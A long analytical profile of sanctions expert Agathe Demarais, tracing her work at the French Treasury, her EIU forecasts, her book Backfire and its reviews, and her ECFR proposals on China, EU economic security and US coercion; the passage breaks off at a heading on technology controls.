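# Agathe Demarais: her career from the French Treasury to the European Council on Foreign Relations

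## Who is Agathe Demarais, and what did she do before joining ECFR?

Agathe Demarais is a French analyst who studies sanctions, trade and export controls. She is a senior policy fellow at the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank that works on European foreign policy, and heads its geoeconomics and technology team.

Her work depends on a few terms that people often use loosely. Sanctions are legal limits on trade, finance or travel that a government imposes to punish or change the conduct of a state, firm or person. In February 2022, for example, the United States and the European Union (EU) cut Russia's central bank off from about half of its $643 billion in reserves. Secondary sanctions are penalties that a government threatens to impose on firms in third countries that deal with a sanctioned party. The French oil company Total left a $4.8 billion Iranian gas project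 in 2018 because of them. Export controls are rules that ban or require a license for selling certain goods, software or technology abroad, such as the American limits on selling advanced chip technology to China.

Economic statecraft is the use of economic tools, such as sanctions, export controls and investment screening, for foreign-policy ends. For example, a government might stop a rival state's company from buying a domestic chip factory. Geoeconomics is the study of how states use economic power against or alongside one another. A typical question in the field is how far Europe's need for Russian gas limited the sanctions it could impose in 2014.

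Demarais does not count tariffs as sanctions. In an early 2023 interview for *How U.S. Sanctions Can Backfire*, an episode of Columbia Energy Exchange, the podcast of Columbia University's energy policy centre, she also distinguished old-style embargoes, like the American one on Cuba, from the financial sanctions that have largely replaced them. Under financial sanctions, Washington forbids a type of transaction, and banks around the world refuse to carry it out because they cannot do without the dollar and American financial channels. Under secondary sanctions, a European or Japanese firm can stay in Iran only if it gives up the American market, and almost no multinational does so.

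### Degrees and banking

Demarais holds master's degrees from Sciences Po Paris and from Columbia University in New York, where she studied on a Fulbright fellowship, an exchange scholarship from the US State Department. She also worked in investment banking in Russia and the United States. These details come from short biographies published by ECFR; CSIS, a Washington think tank that hosted a discussion with her (*Book Event*); Bruegel, a Brussels think tank (*Agathe Demarais*); and the College of Europe, where she is a visiting professor. The biographies share so much wording that they probably go back to one text supplied by her or an employer, so their agreement adds little evidence. None includes the subject or year of either degree, or the name of a bank. She must have worked in banking before about 2011, because her later jobs leave no gap for it.

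ECFR lists five languages for her, including Russian and Arabic (both Levantine and classical), which fits her next two postings.

### The French Treasury in Moscow and Beirut

In both cities Demarais worked for the Direction générale du Trésor (DG Trésor), a directorate of the French finance ministry that keeps its own economic staff in embassies. She joined just as these embassy offices were shifting from export promotion to economic analysis. *Le réseau des services économiques de la direction générale du Trésor*, a report by two senators for the Senate's finance committee (Cozic and Espagnac, 2021), describes how the network changed. Between 2009 and 2012 the government moved 839 export promotion posts to a separate agency, now called Business France. The embassy offices kept economic analysis, negotiation and the largest contracts, and the share of senior grades among their staff rose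 from 27% in 2010 to 48% in 2020. The government told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that the network had some 700 staff in the years around 2013. By January 2021 it had 502.

DG Trésor's *Our international network* lists four tasks for the economic services: analysing the host country's economy and policies, arguing France's case to its authorities, helping to attract investment to France, and supporting French companies that are pursuing large projects or having trouble with officials. Much of this work is writing. An adviser sends Paris notes on the host country's growth and on particular industries, monitors the state's finances as a borrower, and flags risks that could reach the French economy. Economic services also contribute to France's positions at the development banks and prepare the economic part of ministers' visits. They traditionally handle contracts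 with a French export share above €10 million as well.

The Beirut office's work includes a weekly bulletin. The lead item in one issue, DG Trésor's *Guerre au Proche et Moyen-Orient* (2026), covered the regional economic consequences of the first week of the war in Iran. Beirut is a regional office whose area includes the economic services in Amman, Baghdad, Cairo, Jerusalem, Tehran and Tel Aviv. If the area was similar ten years earlier, that would explain why Demarais worked on Iran from Lebanon.

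A 1979 decree places these officials under the ambassador's authority in the host country, but in Paris they report only to DG Trésor. Until July 2014, the finance and foreign ministries quarrelled over who could give them work. An agreement that month, which some of the senators' witnesses compared to Yalta, settled the dispute by requiring the foreign ministry's economic diplomats to send their requests through DG Trésor.

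Sanctions are not among the four tasks, and by 2021 the foreign ministry had its own unit to follow sanctions and other laws that apply outside the country that made them. In Demarais's account, sanctions interrupted her work as a financial attaché in Moscow, where she had covered Russian economic and financial affairs since 2011. In February 2014 she was working at the Winter Olympics in Sochi. After Russia annexed Crimea, she joined a French task force that designed sanctions against Russia, while other French and European agencies did most of the implementation. The task force had to make the measures as robust as possible while sparing European economies. This was hard because the allies had such different amounts at stake. The United States had few economic ties with Russia, while Europe relied partly on Russian energy.

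She then moved to Beirut, where she worked on sanctions against Syria and Iran. She was covering Iran in 2015, when it signed the nuclear deal, which limited its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief.

Her two postings are not in serious doubt. Jentleson, Ashford and colleagues (2024), in *Roundtable Review 16-19*, an academic discussion of her book *Backfire*, place her in Moscow during the Crimea sanctions and then in Beirut, though as reviewers they may have taken this from her. The task force is less certain because it appears only in her own account. The official French sources describe the network but do not mention her. Descriptions of her rank also vary. She calls herself a financial attaché, a real job title in the network, while ECFR says she was an "economic policy adviser" and her publisher's author note in *Backfire* (2022) says "senior policy adviser".

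The sources also disagree on dates. Demarais says she started in Moscow in 2011 and left the civil service in 2017, which fits CSIS's figure of six years at the Treasury. *The Sanctions Age*, a 2023 review of her book in Phenomenal World, puts her in Moscow from 2010 to 2014 and in Beirut from 2014 to 2017. Bruegel's older profile lists five years in Russia and three in the Middle East, without tying them to the Treasury. The three years in the Middle East match the Beirut posting, but the Moscow posting lasted only three or four years, depending on which start date is right. She probably spent the other one or two years in Russia working in banking, though no source confirms this.

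### The Economist Intelligence Unit

In 2017, she left the French civil service for good, describing the move on the podcast as "what nobody does". She went to London to join the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a forecasting company that dates from 1946 and is a sister company of *The Economist*. Its main product, EIU Viewpoint, is a subscription service covering the political and economic outlook for nearly 200 countries. The EIU also gives private briefings, and its customers include companies, financial firms, universities and governments.

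Demarais had become the EIU's global forecasting director by August 2021, though her biographies do not date the promotion. The director oversees the EIU's global outlook, according to Macro Hive, a research firm that interviewed her. The job also made her a public face of the forecasts, so her record there, which is mixed, can be checked, unlike her work at the Treasury.

Covid vaccines came first. The EIU published a map in December 2020 showing when each country could expect to have vaccinated most of its people, and a fuller forecast in January 2021. The Economist's *Vaccine nationalism means that poor countries will be left behind* summarised the forecast, in which rich countries with proven vaccines would cover their most vulnerable citizens by mid-March and most middle-income countries would need until late 2022. Quartz's *When will Africans be vaccinated against the coronavirus* reported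 that Africa would cover 60–70% of its population in 2023, with the poorest countries waiting until 2024 if they got there at all. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, quoted Demarais telling reporters that most developing countries would not have widespread access to vaccines before 2023 "at the earliest".

The forecast drew a lot of criticism at the time for its gloom. It was right about the gap between rich and poor countries. By late August 2021, around 60% of people in higher-income countries had received at least one dose, against 1% in poorer ones, and well under half of Africa's population was vaccinated at the end of 2022. The forecast was badly wrong about China, however. The EIU expected the country's size to prolong its vaccination programme until late 2022, but in September 2021 Chinese authorities reported that more than a billion people were fully vaccinated. The EIU's later review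 of its own record, *Covering coronavirus* (2022), lists ten things it got right and does not include the date for China.

In August 2021 Demarais wrote a report estimating that countries that failed to vaccinate 60% of their people by mid-2022 would lose $2.3 trillion in output over 2022–2025, with emerging economies bearing about two-thirds of the loss. Her team combined the EIU's vaccination dates for around 200 countries with its growth forecasts, according to AFP's *Slow Covid vaccination to cost global economy $2.3 tn* (2021). Asia would lose most in absolute terms. The EIU's press release, reproduced in Scoop's *Delayed Vaccination Timelines Will Cost The Global Economy US$2.3trn*, puts Asia's loss at $1.7 billion, but this must be a slip for $1.7 trillion, since AFP gives the region nearly three-quarters of the total. Sub-Saharan Africa would lose most relative to its size, about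 3% of its forecast GDP.

The $2.3 trillion estimate can't really be checked, because it is the difference between what would happen and what would have happened with faster vaccination, and only the first can be observed. The war in Ukraine also disrupted the same years. Much of the report was about politics, which is more relevant to her later career. It described vaccines as diplomatic tools, concluded that Russia had failed to use them this way and that China had succeeded, and warned of unrest in countries left waiting for them.

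On 3 March 2022, a week after Russia invaded Ukraine, Demarais announced in EIU's *Global economic impacts of the Russia-Ukraine war* (2022) that the EIU would cut its forecast for global growth that year from 3.9% to about 3.4%, and for Europe from 3.9% to about 2%. She expected the sanctions to do little damage outside Russia. She thought the harm would come mainly through the prices of oil, gas, metals and grain.

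The EIU was right to lower its forecast for global growth, but the cut was too small. Later in 2022 it lowered the figure again, to 2.8%, partly because of China's lockdowns. The Economist (2022) translated this into $1 trillion of lost output compared with the forecast from before the war. One of the EIU's core assumptions had been that neither the United States nor the EU would ban Russian oil and gas. President Biden banned American imports of both on 8 March, five days after the forecast, and in June the EU agreed to stop buying seaborne Russian crude. The EIU had also expected oil to stay above $100 a barrel for as long as the fighting lasted, but the price had fallen below that by autumn.

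The EIU was instead too pessimistic about the two countries at war. Its outlook at the end of March, which fills most of Imphal Free Press' *War in Ukraine will stifle growth in G7 economies predicts EIU* (2022), forecast that Russia's economy would shrink by about 10% in 2022 and return to its pre-war size in 2025. It expected Ukraine's economy to shrink by 46.5% and take until 2037 to recover. Ukraine's economy actually shrank by a little under 30%, and Russia's statistics office first reported a fall of 2.1%, which it later revised to a smaller one. Other forecasters made much the same mistake. In April 2022, the World Bank expected declines of 11% for Russia and 45% for Ukraine.

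Demarais was still pessimistic about Russia when she spoke to the Columbia podcast in early 2023. She cited a 4% year-on-year fall in GDP in November 2022 and an 80% fall in car production, and warned that Moscow had turned its statistics into propaganda. Economies usually bounce back the year after a recession, she said, but Russia's would not do so in 2023. By the official figures, it grew by more than 3% that year and passed its pre-war size two years earlier than the EIU had forecast. Some of that growth came from weapons production, which raises GDP without making households better off, and oil also contributed. Demarais doubted China would quickly take all the energy Europe no longer bought. She may have been right about gas, but tankers are easier to redirect than pipelines, and India was already buying very large volumes of Russian crude by the time of the interview.

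## What does "Backfire" argue, and how does it draw on her career?

Columbia University Press published *Backfire: How Sanctions Reshape the World Against U.S. Interests* in November 2022, while Demarais was still at the EIU. She wrote most of it in 2020 and 2021 and was finishing the manuscript when Russia invaded Ukraine, so she could include little about the sanctions that followed. She argues that the United States uses sanctions so often, and with so little thought for their side effects, that they will gradually stop working.

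Part of the idea for "Backfire" came from Beirut. On Columbia Energy Exchange, Demarais recalled a Syrian friend who could not buy his son a bicycle and blamed sanctions. She was very sceptical, and wanted to work out which hardships sanctions cause and which ones people merely blame on them. She didn't say whether the friend was right.

She had learned in Moscow how governments make sanctions. In the same interview, she said that officials get the order "overnight or before yesterday" and that nobody studies the likely damage first. She would like Washington to pay more attention to that damage, but in the book she doubts formal forecasts of costs and benefits, which she calls "crystal ball, fortune telling". Bruce Jentleson, a political scientist who worked on sanctions in two American administrations, replied in the roundtable he wrote with colleagues that existing research allows reasonably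 reliable estimates.

For the rest of her material, Demarais interviewed experts, policymakers and people in sanctioned countries. She also seems to have drawn on her work at the EIU. Daniel Drezner, a sanctions scholar at Tufts University and another member of the roundtable, thought that large parts of the text looked pasted from EIU reports on Iran, Russia and Venezuela, with some events from years earlier still described in the present tense.

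### When sanctions work

In *Why US economic sanctions often fail*, a 2023 podcast from the Washington think tank Brookings, Demarais said that sanctions work best when they are short, have a narrow aim, hit a country with close ties to the United States, leave its people some way to show their discontent, and have the support of American allies. Her example of a short, narrow campaign is the 2018 sanctions on Turkey, which won the release of Andrew Brunson, an American pastor. Her main success story is Iran, against which the United States and Europe acted together from about 2010. Iranians then elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to get the sanctions lifted, and his government signed the nuclear deal in 2015.

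Neither example meets all five conditions. The United States acted alone against Turkey. The campaign against Iran took about five years, and the United States had hardly any trade with Iran left to cut. The conditions are therefore better read as factors that improve the odds of success, and the list doesn't show which matter most. Jentleson also objected to her rule that sanctions work "fast or never", because those against apartheid South Africa worked slowly.

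She adds in the book that a target must believe the sanctions will end if it gives way. Total's exit from Iran in 2018, one of her main cases, therefore matters beyond the company's own losses. According to Phenomenal World, Total left even though it had opened a lobbying office in Washington to protect its Iranian project and its chief executive had appealed to Donald Trump in person at a dinner in Davos. Emma Ashford of the Stimson Center, who also reviewed the book for the roundtable, concluded that governments can no longer simply lift sanctions, because companies stay away for as long as they fear the measures will return.

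### Who pays: the Rusal case

Most of the book is about the burdens that sanctions place on people other than the target. Some are routine, such as compliance work, which occupies more than 15% of staff at many banks. The case of Rusal, a Russian aluminium company, shows the whole process best. Demarais gives it about a dozen pages, and Simon (2023) retells it at length in *A Note of Caution*.

A 2017 law required the US Treasury to list Russia's senior political figures and oligarchs. The Treasury published its list on 29 January 2018, 11 minutes before the deadline, and the names seemed to come straight from the *Forbes* ranking of billionaires. On 6 April it imposed sanctions on several people from the list, including Oleg Deripaska, whose holding company, EN+, controlled Rusal. The sanctions included secondary sanctions, so firms outside the United States also had to stop doing business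 with Rusal.

They did so quickly. The London Metal Exchange refused aluminium without a guarantee that Rusal had not made it, and banks stopped processing the company's payments. Aluminium prices rose 30%. Rusal also owned Europe's largest refinery for alumina, the powder from which smelters make aluminium, at Aughinish in Ireland. The World's *How a Russian aluminum giant escaped the noose of US sanctions* (2018) cites industry sources who said that Rusal halted deliveries from Aughinish to Rio Tinto's smelter in Dunkirk, the largest in Europe. Rusal also stopped supplying four plants run by the German firm Trimet. It feared that American authorities would seize any money it received.

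Washington had not consulted the Europeans, who were furious. The US Treasury first issued a licence that suspended the sanctions on Rusal, then negotiated. In December, The Moscow Times (2018) reported that under the deal Deripaska's voting rights in EN+ would fall to 35%, he would have at most four of twelve board seats, and half the board would be American or British. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on Rusal in January 2019 but kept those on Deripaska. Chinese metal producers had meanwhile profited from the shortage. VTB, a sanctioned Russian state bank, acquired part of EN+, so some of Rusal's profits could now go to the government Washington had meant to punish.

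Two of the book's figures need care. Demarais writes that Rusal produced 10% of the world's aluminium, while *Anatomy of a Muddle* (2019), published by the American Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), gives 6%. The lower figure fits Rusal's 2017 output of roughly 3.7 million tonnes, out of about 63 million worldwide. William Spiegelberger, who wrote the FPRI paper, ran a department at Rusal until the day of the sanctions, but a former employee would have little reason to understate the company's importance. Demarais also writes that 800,000 German jobs were at stake. That is close to the entire workforce of Germany's car industry, so the figure measures how many people worked in an exposed sector, not how many were likely to lose their jobs.

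Lifting the sanctions may also have done harm. IStories' *From Irish Alumina to Russian Rockets* (2026) traces Russia's aluminium supply chain from Guinea, where Rusal gets its bauxite, through Aughinish to Siberia. Still, the case is good evidence that careless sanctions hurt allies and can end up being withdrawn. It does little to show that sanctions are losing their force, because companies around the world abandoned a major supplier almost at once.

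### Ways around the dollar

Demarais explains why sanctions lose force by comparing them to antibiotics, which save lives but breed resistance when overused. Because modern sanctions work through banks, she expects the resistance to appear in finance, and she describes three forms of it.

The simplest is de-dollarization, a shift away from the US dollar in trade, payments and reserves. Her favourite example is trade between Russia and China, most of which has avoided the dollar since 2020. In interviews she said the two countries had switched to roubles and renminbi, but much of that trade had moved into euros, so her written wording, "a currency other than the US dollar", is more accurate. The difference matters because euros give no protection once Europe joins the sanctions, as it did in 2022. Russia's reserves are a stronger example. She said the West could freeze only about half of them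 because Moscow held the rest in gold and non-Western currencies.

A country that drops the dollar may still depend on SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging network through which banks arrange transfers. SWIFT cut off Iranian banks in 2012. China has built an alternative called CIPS, which handled about one-hundredth of SWIFT's volume in early 2023, but some 1,300 banks had connected to it, including American and European ones. Demarais thinks China wants CIPS first as a backup and later as a weapon. In her view, Beijing could one day require foreign firms to use CIPS if they want to sell to China, and then cut off those it wished to punish.

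Her third route is a central bank digital currency. She said that about 300 million people in China already used one and that American sanctions could not affect it. This is the weakest of her three examples, because those people mostly used it to pay shops and bills within China, and sanctions seldom affect such payments. Drezner also complained that her chapter on digital currencies does not distinguish the digital renminbi from cryptocurrencies.

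She accepts that none of these systems alone would do much damage to sanctions. Together, she argues, they would let a sanctioned country keep trading and would hide payments for terrorism or nuclear smuggling that Western agencies can now trace. Europe's attempt shows how hard such a system is to build. In 2019 France, Germany and Britain set up INSTEX, a barter system for trade with Iran, which Demarais calls "clever on paper" but seriously flawed.

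### What reviewers made of it

Robin Kaiser-Schatzlein gave the harshest reading of sanctions in a favorable review of *Backfire*, *The Folly of Sanctions* (The New Republic, December 2022). The review also covered *The Economic Weapon*, Nicholas Mulder's history of sanctions between the world wars, and praised both books for showing how powerful states turned globalization into a weapon. Kaiser-Schatzlein took Demarais's answer to whether sanctions work to be "a resounding no", and ended by wishing that anti-war protesters would oppose sanctions as well as bombs.

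Demarais writes that "most of the time, nations resist and sanctions fail". But she has repeatedly said that the book is not against sanctions, and on the Brookings podcast she called those on Russia "extremely effective". By her own five conditions, they should do badly, because they are long, broad and aimed at an autocracy. She judges them effective by a different standard. In her 2024 reply to the roundtable, she said they aim to show resolve, make the war harder to pay for and equip, and slowly deprive Russia's energy industry of technology, none of which requires Vladimir Putin to change his mind. This is a reasonable way to judge the Russian measures, but many of the "failed" sanctions in the book might look better by the same standard.

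Daniel McDowell, a political scientist at Syracuse University, praised her attention to unintended consequences but disagreed about Nord Stream 2, the pipeline built to carry more Russian gas to Germany. Demarais presents the American sanctions against it as a mistake that divided allies. McDowell answered that Washington had been right, because with the pipeline running, Europe would have depended even more on Russian gas in 2022 and responded more weakly to the invasion of Ukraine. Demarais has conceded that building it "wasn't a great idea", but maintains that the Americans went too far, for instance when members of Congress wanted sanctions on dockworkers in German ports. McDowell has the better case. The allies acted together within days of the invasion, so the quarrel can't have done much lasting harm.

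Drezner lists many historical errors in the book. For example, Demarais dates American foreign-policy sanctions to the 1950s, which leaves out the Embargo Act of 1807. Her reply doesn't mention these errors. They hardly affect her argument about the present, but they make the book less reliable as a history. The roundtable's reviewers also wanted to know what Washington should do instead of sanctions, and she offers little beyond working with allies.

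Phenomenal World's reviewer challenged the subtitle, concluding that if sanctions are reshaping the world, they are doing so in America's favour. The reviewer argued that allies obey and that adversaries cannot build a working alternative while the dollar remains central. Much of the book's own evidence supports this view. European governments wanted companies to stay in Iran, but Total left. INSTEX achieved little, and Rusal's customers fled.

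The currency data mostly support the objection too. The Atlantic Council's *Dollar Dominance Monitor* puts the dollar at 58% of the world's foreign reserves and the euro at 20%. The dollar's share has fallen from around 70% at the turn of the century, but the fall began before most of the sanctions Demarais writes about. Liao, Prasad and Zhang (2026), in *Financial Innovation and the International Monetary System*, find that the dollar still dominates most of global finance, with the euro and renminbi competing in a second tier. They also expect dollar-backed digital tokens to strengthen the dollar, though one of the three works for Circle, which issues such tokens.

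Some evidence also supports her mechanism. Goldberg and Hannaoui, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that financial sanctions are associated with lower dollar shares in central banks' reserves, especially where a bank already has the foreign currency it needs for emergencies. La Tribune's *Les banques centrales accélèrent leur diversification du dollar vers l’or et l’euro* (2026) reports that 32% of reserve managers were considering holding more gold, 16% more euros, and only 5% more dollars. Sanctions are only one possible reason. Rogelberg's *Different from anything in the past 80 years of dollar dominance* (2026) reports economists' warnings that the war in Iran and American trade policy have damaged trust in the US financial system.

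### Has she changed her mind about the dollar?

In December 2024 Demarais called her book's focus on China's financial alternatives "prescient". She wrote that about half of China's cross-border trade was by then in renminbi, partly because of its growing trade with Russia. She sounded different in Carnegie India's podcast *Export Controls, Sanctions, and Trusted Partnerships*, published on 24 November 2026, whose episode note summarises her position as "The data shows little de-dollarization."

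This is less of a reversal than it looks, because she never forecast that the renminbi would replace the dollar. In February 2023 she called that unrealistic while China restricts the movement of money across its borders. She thought a "fragmented financial landscape" of dollar, euro and renminbi blocs was most likely, and that it would take time to form. Sanctioned countries can also stop using the dollar without changing the global totals much. Russia's trade can move into renminbi while companies in Brazil or Japan carry on as before.

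Her timetable is harder to defend. On the Columbia podcast she said that sanctions might become ineffective "in a few decades", and four years of flat data hardly affect a forecast that long. But around the same time she also wrote that unilateral American sanctions might have "little bite" within a decade, or by about 2032. Even if Russia and China trade without dollars, that would happen only if companies in other countries stopped fearing the loss of the American market, and there is little sign of this. The difference between 2022 and 2026 is therefore mainly about timing. Her forecast for the next few decades could still prove right, but her ten-year forecast already looks too fast.

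## What does she do at ECFR, and what has she proposed there?

At ECFR, Demarais's job is to propose policy, and she now writes mainly for European governments. Reviewers of *Backfire* complained that she offered few alternatives to sanctions, and some of her advice at ECFR is to use them more forcefully.

Mark Leonard, who directs ECFR, co-founded it in 2007. PubAffairs Bruxelles, a website that republishes policy papers, calls it the first pan-European think tank. George Soros's Open Society Foundations have backed it from the start, and other foundations, governments and companies also give money. ECFR takes no collective positions, so its fellows can disagree in print, as they have over how to handle Donald Trump.

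### Her post and outside roles

Demarais probably joined ECFR in 2023. None of her biographies gives a date, but she was still at the EIU in December 2022, and Taipei Times (2024) described her as an ECFR senior policy fellow in September 2024.

Her job has grown since then. The European Leadership Network, a security policy group she belongs to, lists her as senior policy fellow for geoeconomics, which seems to be her original title. She was head of ECFR's "geoeconomics initiative" when she presented her work on Taiwan at a Berlin event called *Lessons from Ukraine*, and she still had that title in March 2025. Her title was expanded to include technology later that year. Her team's wide remit includes trade disputes, non-Western finance, the green transition and new technologies, according to ECFR's *Geoeconomics and tech* page. She also co-leads Re:Order, a project on competing visions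 of the global order and on how economic strength becomes political influence.

Outside ECFR, she teaches at the College of Europe, writes a column for *Foreign Policy*, and is a permanent adviser to the policy planning unit of the French foreign ministry. She is therefore advising the government she left in 2017, though her ECFR profile doesn't list the subjects she advises on. The role is relevant to her recommendations on EU policy because France helps decide that policy.

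ECFR also co-chaired the Think7 in 2026 with IDDRI, a Paris institute that works on sustainable development. The Think7 is the official group through which think tanks send ideas to the G7, which France chaired that year.

### Sanctions for a Taiwan crisis

Demarais set out her plan for Taiwan in ECFR's *Hard, fast, and where it hurts*, published on 19 September 2024. She imagines that in 2028 Western intelligence services conclude that China is about to blockade the island and then invade, and she asks what the EU could threaten to change Beijing's mind.

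She thinks China would expect American sanctions and would already have accepted their cost. It probably would not expect 27 European governments to agree on tough measures, just as Russia did not expect the EU to ban its seaborne oil. A credible European threat would therefore add costs Beijing had not planned for.

She doubts that financial sanctions against China would work, for the reasons she gave in *Backfire*. CIPS, China's alternative to SWIFT, had kept growing since the book came out and by 2024 connected nearly 1,600 banks. Freezing China's reserves would not cause a currency crisis, because a country with an $800 billion current account surplus keeps earning foreign money. Her argument is stronger here than in the book's forecast about the dollar, because China only needs to pay for its own imports in an emergency.

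That leaves trade. About 60% of what the EU buys from China is machinery and parts that European factories need, so a complete import ban would be very painful. Another 30% or so is finished consumer goods. Demarais proposes that the EU and the rest of the G7 target two groups of these: electrical goods such as phones and kettles, and cheap items such as clothes, shoes and toys. Governments could ban them or impose tariffs above 50%, which she expects would stop the trade. Together these sales make up about a fifth of China's exports.

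She also wants the measures to come all at once. She argues that weak sanctions work like a vaccine, helping the target resist stronger ones. In March 2022 Western governments cut only seven Russian banks off from SWIFT. Russian companies sent their payments through other banks, and the number of Russian banks using CIPS has roughly doubled since. Russia also adapted to the price cap on its oil by spending nearly $9 billion on tankers with no Western ties.

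Demarais opposes the EU copying American secondary sanctions. China is the largest trading partner of most countries, and many of them might choose China if Europe forced them to choose. Those that lost Western trade would also buy more from China, which would weaken the sanctions' effect. She suggests that G7 central banks instead threaten to cut some countries off from swap lines, arrangements through which central banks lend each other currency. In practice this is close to a secondary sanction, though she says it would allow some trade with China.

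The plan's weak point is the size of the threat. Exports make up nearly 20% of China's GDP, so a fifth of them comes to about 4% of GDP, and less after subtracting imported parts. Demarais cites a Bloomberg estimate that a war over Taiwan could cost China up to 17% of GDP in its first year. A government prepared to accept that might well accept a few points more. Fighting could also stop the trade before any ban did. She answers that the EU must make clear the bans would last for years, but Beijing has most reason to doubt this part of the threat, because EU sanctions need unanimity and the EU has to renew its economic sanctions on Russia every six months.

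She mostly sets Chinese retaliation aside, though she says export bans would not appeal to Beijing because they would cost it more revenue. That is plausible for machinery but not for rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, which earn China little and are hard for European industry to replace. A more recent brief on her team's page describes China's rare-earth monopoly as leverage that Beijing uses deliberately. Another brief, ECFR's *The Taiwan test* (2025), goes beyond economic measures and argues for helping Taiwan defend itself.

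### A network to run Europe's economic tools

Even if all 27 EU governments agreed on sanctions against China, they would apply them differently. Demarais and Abraham Newman addressed this problem in their March 2025 brief, *No brain, no brawn*. Newman is a Georgetown University political scientist who co-wrote a book on how America weaponized the world economy.

The EU adopts sanctions jointly, but each member state carries them out. A company that wants a licence for an otherwise banned deal can look for the most lenient member state. Governments must tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, about the licences they grant, but it cannot overrule them. The maximum fine for breaking sanctions is €900,000 in the Netherlands and €18,000 in Sweden. Germany leaves the work to its central bank and an export control office, which treat it as technical compliance. In France, the Treasury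 and the foreign ministry handle sanctions together as foreign policy, which Demarais knew from her time on the Crimea task force. In 2024 the EU commissioned a chart of who handles financial sanctions in each country, but it had not shared the chart with member states by early 2025.

Demarais and Newman propose an EU Economic Security Network. Every government would have to name its representatives, who would meet regularly with EU officials. A small secretariat would organise the meetings, and working groups would follow particular sanctions programmes. An enforcement task force would look for loopholes and agree on one set of answers to companies' questions. The network would begin with sanctions and later add export controls and investment screening. It could also train customs officers in countries that banned goods often pass through, such as Kyrgyzstan and Turkey. An article in Foreign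 Affairs (2024) had already called for a European economic security network the previous November.

Their main model is the European Medicines Agency, which brings together national experts on drugs, but their network would have less power. A drugmaker can get one authorisation for the whole EU through the agency, whereas each government in the network would still decide on its own sanctions licences and could remain lenient. Demarais and Newman chose this limit deliberately, because governments regard these tools as their own and would resist a stronger body. They rely on officials not wanting to look incompetent in front of their peers. That might get weak agencies more staff, but it seems unlikely to stop a government from granting generous licences to protect its own companies.

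The Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies (SIEPS) published a rival plan in 2026, *Governing Economic Security*. It also recommends a network, based on a similar worry that member states will resist new powers for the Commission. The SIEPS network would use senior officials to give governments a larger part in shaping EU policy, while Demarais and Newman start with the people who apply sanctions. Their version is better suited to dealing with uneven fines and licences, and the SIEPS one to handling disagreements about what the EU should do.

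Calcara and Doppen (2026), writing for a research centre at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, raise a difficulty for any such plan. Companies want predictable rules, but common procedures can slow governments down when they need to act quickly on intelligence.

No EU body appears to have adopted the network. The Commission has heard the case for it, since Denis Redonnet, a deputy director-general responsible for trade and economic security, spoke at ECFR's online discussion of the proposal. The EU presented a new policy paper on economic security in December 2025, but the following month Calcara and Doppen wrote that national approaches to investment screening and export controls still differed.

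One of her earlier proposals came closer to being adopted. In an article published before the current European Commission took office in late 2024, Demarais called for a vice-president for geoeconomics. EU leaders instead appointed a commissioner for trade and economic security, but there is no evidence that her article influenced them.

### How to answer Trump

In September 2025, eight months into Trump's second term, Demarais addressed American pressure on Europe. The United States had put tariffs on nearly all its imports from the EU. She thought it might next push investors to choose between America and China, or force the dollar down against the euro, which would make European exports more expensive.

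Her advice, in the summary that appeared as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Ride the wave*, was to "keep calm and carry on". The EU should stay united, avoid retaliation that would damage its own economies, and stop fighting American policies that won't change. It should also use the crisis to pass reforms that had been too controversial before. She listed five:

- remove more barriers inside the EU's single market, so that exporters who lose American customers can sell more at home;
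- use access to the European market for digital services as leverage;
- change financial rules so that more money reaches innovative companies;
- increase the euro's role in the world;
- prepare for fights over exchange rates.

Most of these would be useful whoever was president, which is the best argument for the plan. But they would take years and give Washington little reason to stop. Her colleague Tobias Gehrke had already taken a tougher line that March in *Brussels holdem* (Gehrke, 2025). The paper compared the dispute to a card game in which Europe holds better cards than it realises, and set out ways to retaliate in areas from trade to finance.

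Her approach faced its hardest test in January 2026, when Trump threatened eight European countries with new tariffs for resisting an American takeover of Greenland. The tariffs would start at 10% on 1 February and rise to 25% in June. Bruegel's *The end of the Turnberry truce* (2026) urged the EU to prepare to retaliate with trade measures. Deepening the single market could not address tariffs due in less than two weeks.

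By about June 2026 Demarais was helping to plan for retaliation, which she had mainly warned against nine months earlier, in 2025. She wrote "Mitigate, deter, escalate" with Gehrke and José Ignacio Torreblanca, another ECFR colleague. A summary titled *Europe's strategic options to counter US economic coercion under Trump 2.0* lists the pressures on Europe, including tariffs, dependence on the dollar, the threats over Greenland and Europe's exclusion from talks on Ukraine. They proposed that Europe reduce its vulnerability, discourage further pressure and, if necessary, escalate. The reforms in "Ride the wave" serve the first of these aims, and she had already wanted to use the digital market as leverage.

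Planning a response may be easier than getting governments to agree to one. The EU has had a law meant for this kind of pressure, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, since December 2023. But a majority of governments must first agree that coercion is taking place, as Lukas Schaupp explains in *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a November 2026 paper from the Global Trade Policy Observatory. Hesitant governments can therefore block a response before anyone has proposed one. Schaupp would let the Commission make that finding and leave the response to the member states. Demarais and Newman's network would not solve this problem, because it would help governments carry out decisions they had already made.

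### "Interdependence, revised"

In 2026, Demarais wrote "Interdependence, revised" with Chiara Malaponti of ECFR. They took the form from Gustave Flaubert's *Dictionary of Received Ideas*, a satirical list of things respectable people repeated without thinking. They test eight common beliefs about the world economy against data, then write a new definition for each and explain what it means for the EU.

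ECFR has also held a series of events on beliefs of this kind, including that the world is about to abandon the dollar, that China would replace the West as Russia's customer and supplier after 2022, and that China has a tight grip on Europe's critical raw materials. On raw materials, ECFR says the data give a more "nuanced picture". This doesn't contradict the warning about rare earths, because they are only a few of the materials on Europe's critical list.

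Demarais and Malaponti find in the report that the eurozone imports roughly three times as much intellectual property, such as patents, software and trademarks, as it exports. Banque de France (2026) does not give that ratio, but its figures for trade with the United States are consistent with it. Intellectual property is the main driver of the euro area's services imports from America, and the services deficit reached a record €144 billion in 2024. Since 2022, the deficits in services and investment income have cancelled out the euro area's surplus in goods.

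Part of the imbalance comes from tax planning. American technology and drug companies hold licences through Irish subsidiaries, and the subsidiaries' payments to their parent companies count as European imports. The ratio therefore probably overstates how much European businesses depend on foreign technology.

The dependence is still large enough to complicate her advice on Trump. In the Taiwan plan, Europe has leverage because its consumers can do without Chinese kettles and toys for a while. European companies would find it much harder to stop using American software, so carrying out a threat to close the digital market would hurt Europe more, which makes the threat less believable.

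## How did she come to write about technology controls, and what does she say of them?

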